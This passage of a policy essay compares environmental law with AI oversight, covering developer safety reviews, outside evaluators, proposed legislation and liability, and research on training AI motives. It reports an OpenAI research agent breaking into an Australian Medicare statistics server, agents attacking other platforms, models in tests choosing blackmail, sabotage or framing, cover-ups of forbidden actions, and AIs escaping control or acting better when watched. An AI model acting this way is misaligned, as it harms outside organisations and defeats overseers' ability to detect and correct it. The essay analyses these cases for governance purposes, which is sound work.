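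OpenAI described the replacement in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A model now goes through a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. These reviews are the kind of pause Selbst had in mind, and unlike the toad survey at Kihansi, they come early enough for the plan to change. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for the next step. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as *Waddenzee* did with the Dutch cockle dredgers. But a developer that reviews its own safety case doesn't have to convince any outside body, as the Dutch authorities had to convince a court.

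OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and says a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. But OpenAI chose when to pause and when to resume, and outsiders who thought 1 October was too early had no way to object.

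### A second opinion on Anthropic

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* credits NEPA with giving environmental scientists a role in review. The closest equivalent for frontier AI is a small number of outside evaluators.

One of them, METR, examined Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and said in November that the report had understated how fast the company's AI research was accelerating. It also published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for which Anthropic had given it internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

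The company underestimated the harm, which is unsurprising because American agencies tended to do the same with their own projects. One report by one company is little evidence, but it gives no reason to think that AI developers judge their own work any better.

The correction may have hastened an announcement by Anthropic, though the company may have been about to make it anyway. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

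METR's position is also weaker than a wildlife agency's. Anthropic decided what METR could see and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. METR can also only publish its disagreement, which lacks the legal force of a jeopardy finding.

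Some developers say they want assessment to be less voluntary. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules and supports two California bills on independent assessment, one to set up a system for it and one to set standards for the auditors. Standards would help limit clients' ability to shop around for the assessor most likely to give a favourable answer, a problem environmental consultants know well.

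### A government veto

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlining legislation that would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block training it judged too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

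The statute combines the main tools of environmental law: mandatory review, an independent estimate and a veto point. The proposed waiting period is shorter than the time allowed for formal consultation on a listed species.

The news site Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", which means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves. The objection deserves an answer, because Anthropic can afford evaluators and lawyers, and a new rival might struggle to. Nicholas Bagley had the same worry about procedure in general. Amodei's plan is meant for frontier developers, so it should spare most small companies, but it could still make it harder for them to catch up.

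The record of the Endangered Species Act suggests a different worry, that the government would hardly ever use the veto, or would waive it in the name of national security, as it did in the Gulf of Mexico. Officials who think their country is in a race to build AI would be under at least as much pressure. They could also use the power for bad reasons, as the stop order on the Revolution Wind project showed.

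### The Medicare portal

None of these arrangements helped the outsiders much in the best-documented case so far. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers were using the agent to study public spending on medicines. The task was harmless, but one way of doing it involved breaking into someone else's computer.

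Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from documents the government released to parliament. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from another health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It also read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

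The direct harm seems to have been slight. The portal holds statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's personal information. Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Australians had no notice before the break-in or for a long time after it. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of "billions" of past runs. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) explains that the company began this review after its agents attacked several platforms during tests in July. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* identifies one of those platforms as the software-sharing site Hugging Face.

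OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, and it reached the prime minister's office nine days after it was sent. The public heard on 24 September, 97 days after the break-in. OpenAI was responsible for 83 of those days and the Australian government for the other 14.

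Nobody in Australia could have objected in advance either. OpenAI's governance framework, published three weeks before the break-in, deals with catastrophic and systemic risks, and a leak of health statistics is neither. A developer would have needed permission to dig up the car park outside Services Australia, but as far as is known, no rule required OpenAI to consider what a research agent might do to the websites it visited.

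### Who pays?

The remedies were hardly better. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the break-in had violated any Australian law. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wanted the government to prosecute OpenAI. But the lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that this would be difficult, because unauthorised access to data is an offence that depends on what the accused knew or intended. An agent isn't a legal person, so prosecutors would have to prove what the company or someone who worked there knew or intended. That is very hard if the agent did something nobody had asked for or foreseen.

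OpenAI apologised and will not face criminal penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Services Australia might be able to recover the cost of investigating and repairing the portal. Patients would have little to claim for unless someone found that the agent had taken their records. Liability law offers little here because, luckily, there was so little damage to prove. It failed the Elwha salmon for a different reason, which was that nobody could prove how many fish had been lost.

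In November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review and promised legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says a new regulator could penalise AI companies that ignore safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. Incident reports would go to the government, so a private company or patient harmed by an agent would still depend on officials to tell them.

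The review also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" harm, which would apply where a company's model does something harmful and the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. This would avoid the problem Hattie described, because prosecutors would no longer need to show that anyone intended the break-in. Whether a company was liable would depend largely on what counts as reasonable. Walsh thought OpenAI could simply have disconnected the agent from the internet, as it has since done with frontier training.

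Heavier penalties could discourage companies from looking for incidents, though. OpenAI learned of the break-in by searching its old records, and a company that never searched would have had nothing to report. American landowners faced a similar choice under the Endangered Species Act, and many kept biologists off their land. Perhaps for this reason, the Australian review also recommended exploring legal protection for developers who promptly disclose incidents and near misses, as Bot Mutiny notes. The government will have to protect honest reporting without letting disclosure excuse the harm.

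Fines go to the state, but other proposals would pay the victim. A revised EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People will be able to claim for injury, damaged property or destroyed private data without proving that the maker was careless. Only individuals can claim, so a European agency like Services Australia could not. The European Commission had also proposed a directive on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

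A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 dealt with bystanders more directly. It would have made developers pay when their models injured people who were not using them, if a human who did the same thing would have been liable. Developers would have had to pay even if they had been careful. The legislature did not pass the bill that year.

The law professor Gabriel Weil had argued for this kind of strict liability in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, and would let courts award extra damages when a small accident shows that a much larger one could easily have happened. Those damages would suit a case like the Medicare break-in, where the agent might have reached a more sensitive system. But only someone who had suffered a loss could bring the claim.

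Environmental law has a more direct way to ensure that money is available. Since 1977, American coal companies have had to post a bond before they dig a surface mine, and they get it back only after they have restored the land. An AI developer could likewise deposit money before giving agents access to the internet, and anyone an agent harmed could claim against it. Setting the amount would be difficult. An inspector can measure a planned pit and estimate the cost of filling it in, but a developer may not know what its agents have done even after the fact. OpenAI took almost two months to discover that its agent had been active in Australia.

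## Where does the comparison between builders and AI break down?

People compared AI with dam builders long before an AI agent broke into a government website. In October 2015 the physicist Stephen Hawking answered questions on Reddit, and *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces what he said about AI. Hawking thought the danger was competence, not malice. In his example, the head of a hydroelectric project may have nothing against ants, but if the dam floods a valley with an anthill in it, the ants drown. He did not want humanity to end up in the ants' position. Tegmark, also a physicist, tells the same story in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*.

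Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, prefers a comparison with gorillas. In a passage from *Human Compatible* (2019) quoted by NZ Herald, he describes "the gorilla problem", which is that apes now have "essentially no future" beyond what humans let them have. The general worry in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) is that intelligence gives humans power over other species, so people who build something more intelligent than themselves must find a way to keep power over it forever. In both comparisons, AI is the builder and people are the bystanders.

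### Two readings of the human record

Pessimists think the strong ignore the weak unless someone makes them stop, and they have a lot of evidence. Thomas Aldwell dammed the Elwha without a fish passage, although state law required one. The Endangered Species Act is much stricter, but the Fish and Wildlife Service hardly ever finds that an action would jeopardize a listed species, and a committee exempted oil companies across the Gulf of Mexico from the Act. Even the money spent on wildlife partly serves people. Figures in *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, by Moore, Stokes and colleagues, imply that federal and state agencies spent about $25 billion on listed species between 1993 and 2016. Around 40% of it went to salmon and steelhead, which people catch and eat.

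The optimists' best evidence is that these laws exist at all. Animals can't threaten Congress, yet the Senate passed the Endangered Species Act by 92 votes to none. Five years later, the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam to protect a three-inch fish that nobody ate. Moore and colleagues compared government spending on 36 listed species with surveys of what people would pay to save them. For the vast majority, the public's total was higher than the government's spending, even on cautious assumptions. Survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state, but their answers suggest that concern for animals goes well beyond what governments spend.

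Each side is right about a different group of people. Builders mostly changed their plans because someone could force them to. The voters who wanted them forced had nothing to fear from the animals, but they also gave up very little. The costs fell on people like a logger in North Carolina or a farmer short of water in California. A powerful AI that spared people would have to limit itself and bear the losses, which humans have done less often.

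### When nobody is stronger than the builder

Environmental law depends on somebody being able to overrule the builder. The Tennessee Valley Authority obeyed the Supreme Court's order to stop work on a dam that threatened the snail darter, a small fish, because the government could have forced it to. Congress wanted the dam finished, though, and overrode the ruling about 15 months later.

Today's AI agents are closer to the Tennessee Valley Authority than to Congress. Developers can shut an agent down, and governments can fine developers, so bans and liability still work roughly as they do for a mining company. The UK AI Security Institute's escape tests suggest that this control is imperfect, but an agent that escapes a weak sandbox is still far from being able to defy a government. A far more capable AI might copy itself onto computers its developer doesn't control, or make itself so useful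 that no official dares to stop it, and fines or jeopardy findings would then do little to restrain it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, is concerned with situations where an AI could go rogue and succeed. His *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) treats controlling what an AI wants in those situations as a separate problem from controlling which options it has. Nearly all environmental law controls options. It makes felling trees illegal or expensive, whether or not the owner cares about the woodpeckers that live in them.

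Good motives are also hard to test in the situations where they matter most. A developer can't safely give an AI a real chance to take over to see whether it declines, so the developer has to generalise from situations where a takeover attempt would fail. This is like judging whether a landowner respects woodpeckers only by what the landowner does on days when the inspector visits.

Prohibitions, veto points and liability therefore all weaken as an AI becomes more capable, so they are most useful during training and before release, while people can still enforce them. This favours proposals such as Dario Amodei's, which would let a government block risky training, over rules that apply only after a system is deployed.

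### Eagles and mussels

Hawking's choice of ants was apt, because people rarely protect animals like ants. The economist Donald Coursey asked Americans how important it was to save each of 247 threatened land animals. High Country News reported that bald eagles, whooping cranes and grizzly bears ranked highest, while rats, bats, beetles and mussels ranked lowest. Federal spending followed the same pattern, with nearly $5 million for each Florida panther recovered and little or nothing for the Tooth Cave spider.

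The Endangered Species Act is supposed to prevent this, at least in listing decisions, which officials must base only on science. But public opinion and an animal's appearance still have an indirect influence, according to Choices, an economics magazine. In *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation*, Metrick and Weitzman (1996) analysed both listing and spending and found that "visceral" traits, such as a species' size and whether people consider it a higher form of life, mattered much more than scientific ones, such as how endangered it was. Their earlier working paper, *Patterns of behavior in biodiversity preservation* (1994), names the bald eagle, the grizzly bear and the Florida scrub jay as popular animals that received a lot of attention despite fairly low risk.

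That may overstate the problem. Metrick and Weitzman studied only vertebrates, and Moore's team repeated the analysis on about 64,500 species and subspecies, including plants and insects. The most endangered were far more likely to be listed, and a one-step rise on the government's three-step threat scale was associated with about 15% more spending. Moore's team found no clear favourites among the vertebrates, although missing data forced them to leave the bald eagle and the salmon out of the spending analysis. But vertebrates received far more money than plants and invertebrates did. The team's estimates imply that an invertebrate received less than a fifth as much as an otherwise similar amphibian, and a plant less than a sixth.

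An AI could easily pick up the same preferences, since it learns from what people have written. Arturs Kanepajs and colleagues have found that language models treat some kinds of animal better than others. If a future AI protected people the way Americans protect wildlife, how well it protected them would depend a lot on whether it favored them, as Americans favor eagles over mussels.

Any mechanism that needs a list of who counts can miss bystanders who aren't on it. This applies to the Endangered Species Act and to "considerate" agents, whose reward depends on other people's prospects. Impact measures such as attainable utility preservation (AUP) need no such list, and Europe's habitat rules rely on one less, since protecting a whole marsh also protects the beetles in it.

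Whoever grants protection can also take it back. After the snail darter ruling, Congress created a committee that could grant exemptions. *Preservation of Species*, a law journal article, objected that this gave officials a complicated way to appeal hard cases without settling what should happen in them. The rollbacks of 2026 went further, and the animals had no say in them. AI developers can also rewrite the documents that protect outsiders, as OpenAI did when it let users override the principle on side effects. Ecuador made its rights of nature harder to remove by putting them in the constitution. Similarly, a statute would protect outsiders affected by AI better than a company policy would, especially if it were hard to amend.

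### Bystanders who can speak

People, unlike ants, can object. Christopher Stone had to explain how a guardian could know what a river needs, but villagers can say for themselves whether they want their houses flooded. Public comment, lawsuits and claims for damages should therefore work better for people harmed by AI than they did for fish.

This advantage has limits. The Lower Elwha Klallam could explain exactly how the dam had harmed them, but for decades nobody with power had to listen. People also need to know something is happening before they can object, and Australians learned of the Medicare break-in 97 days late.

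Russell has proposed a way to design AI systems to consult the people they affect. In what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a system a fixed objective, which it pursues as well as it can. If the objective leaves out the village, the system has no reason to ask the villagers anything. Russell would make the system uncertain about what people want. The warehouse agent would then treat an objection from the village as evidence about its own goal, so it would have a reason to ask before draining the meadow. He argues that such machines would be more deferential and easier to control.

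This could partly make up for the lack of a stronger enforcer, because the agent would stop without being forced. It does much less to protect lapwings, which can't answer questions. An agent that learned mainly from complaints what to protect would spare the village but might still build on the lapwings' nests. People also don't all complain equally, as Cape Wind's rich neighbours showed. And since AI can now write thousands of objections, agents and officials will find it harder to tell how many people actually mind.

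### Too many decisions for a permit office

The Fish and Wildlife Service handled roughly 12,000 consultations a year in the period Malcom and Li studied, whereas OpenAI's models have completed billions of runs. If a company's agents complete a billion runs and only one in a thousand could hurt an outsider, there are a million cases to review. At that rate, the service would need more than 80 years to review them.

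Reviewing each action separately, as section 7 does, can't work for AI agents because even an office with excellent staff couldn't keep up. Automated reviewers could, but they may share the agent's blind spots. Copies of one model also share mistakes, so a flaw in a widely used model could appear in thousands of places on the same day, whereas a careless builder ruins one valley. Each harm might be too small for anyone to investigate, as with the sea walls that gradually use up a turtle beach.

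Plan-level review is a better fit. Officials could study a type of agent once, exempt low-risk actions such as reading public web pages, and require individual approval only for irreversible actions. They would need to watch the exemptions carefully, given what happened with the oil and gas wells that Congress excluded from fuller study.

The same speed makes AI much easier to experiment on. Nobody can build the same highway both with and without an impact study, which is why NEPA's effects remain so uncertain after more than fifty years. A developer can give an agent the same task a thousand times with a rule and a thousand times without it, and count how often it harms an outsider. The main problem is that a model may behave unusually well when it recognises a test.

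### Concern that can be trained

An AI developer can try to shape a model's concerns directly, before the model acts. No law could make Aldwell care about salmon, and NEPA's supporters hoped that years of writing studies would slowly change how agencies thought.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on older Claude models, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with a larger set of these examples.

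The researchers then tried a quite different kind of example, in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This training worked about as well as training on the largest set, using one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did best on a broader test of misbehaviour. Reasons mattered here too, since the rate went back up to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution more closely.

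In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail. A model that has learned why it shouldn't hurt people seems better prepared for a new situation than one that has learned a list of forbidden acts. Environmental law can't do much to teach builders those reasons, which may be why they keep finding the gaps between its rules.

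Lindsey (2026), however, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions unwanted behaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including hacking aimed at real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic has published an assessment of four incidents in which the bystanders were other organisations, whose systems Claude models got into without permission.

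The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Kutasov's team also saw poor generalisation. Training on cases close to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct may have depended on the name. Only some training carries over, and developers can't yet reliably predict which. The researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss.

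Developers may quickly get better at training AI agents to weigh bystanders. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods that reduced ten kinds of failure, such as deception. The best methods also worked on larger models and on tests they had not been designed for. But public tests could already measure those failures. No comparable test exists for whether an agent would drain a meadow to save its employer money, so developers don't know how much today's training helps prevent that.

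Even partly successful training would make mandatory review, the mildest tool in environmental law, more useful. A study of a project's harms changes the project mainly when whoever reads it wants to avoid those harms, and a well-trained agent might want to. Such an agent would also have less reason to inflate a baseline or split up a project to get below a threshold.

Dropping the prohibitions in return would be risky. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model directly on a test can hide bad behaviour without removing much of it, so an auditor who shares the test with the developer may no longer be able to spot the problem. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers on that project, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about later ones.

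Overseers of AI may eventually be able to check motives in a way that environmental inspectors never could. Lindsey's team is working on tools that examine a model's internal activity directly, partly because its written reasoning is becoming less informative. If the tools work, an overseer could look for signs that an agent had noticed the lapwings and decided to ignore them, even if its impact statement did not mention them.
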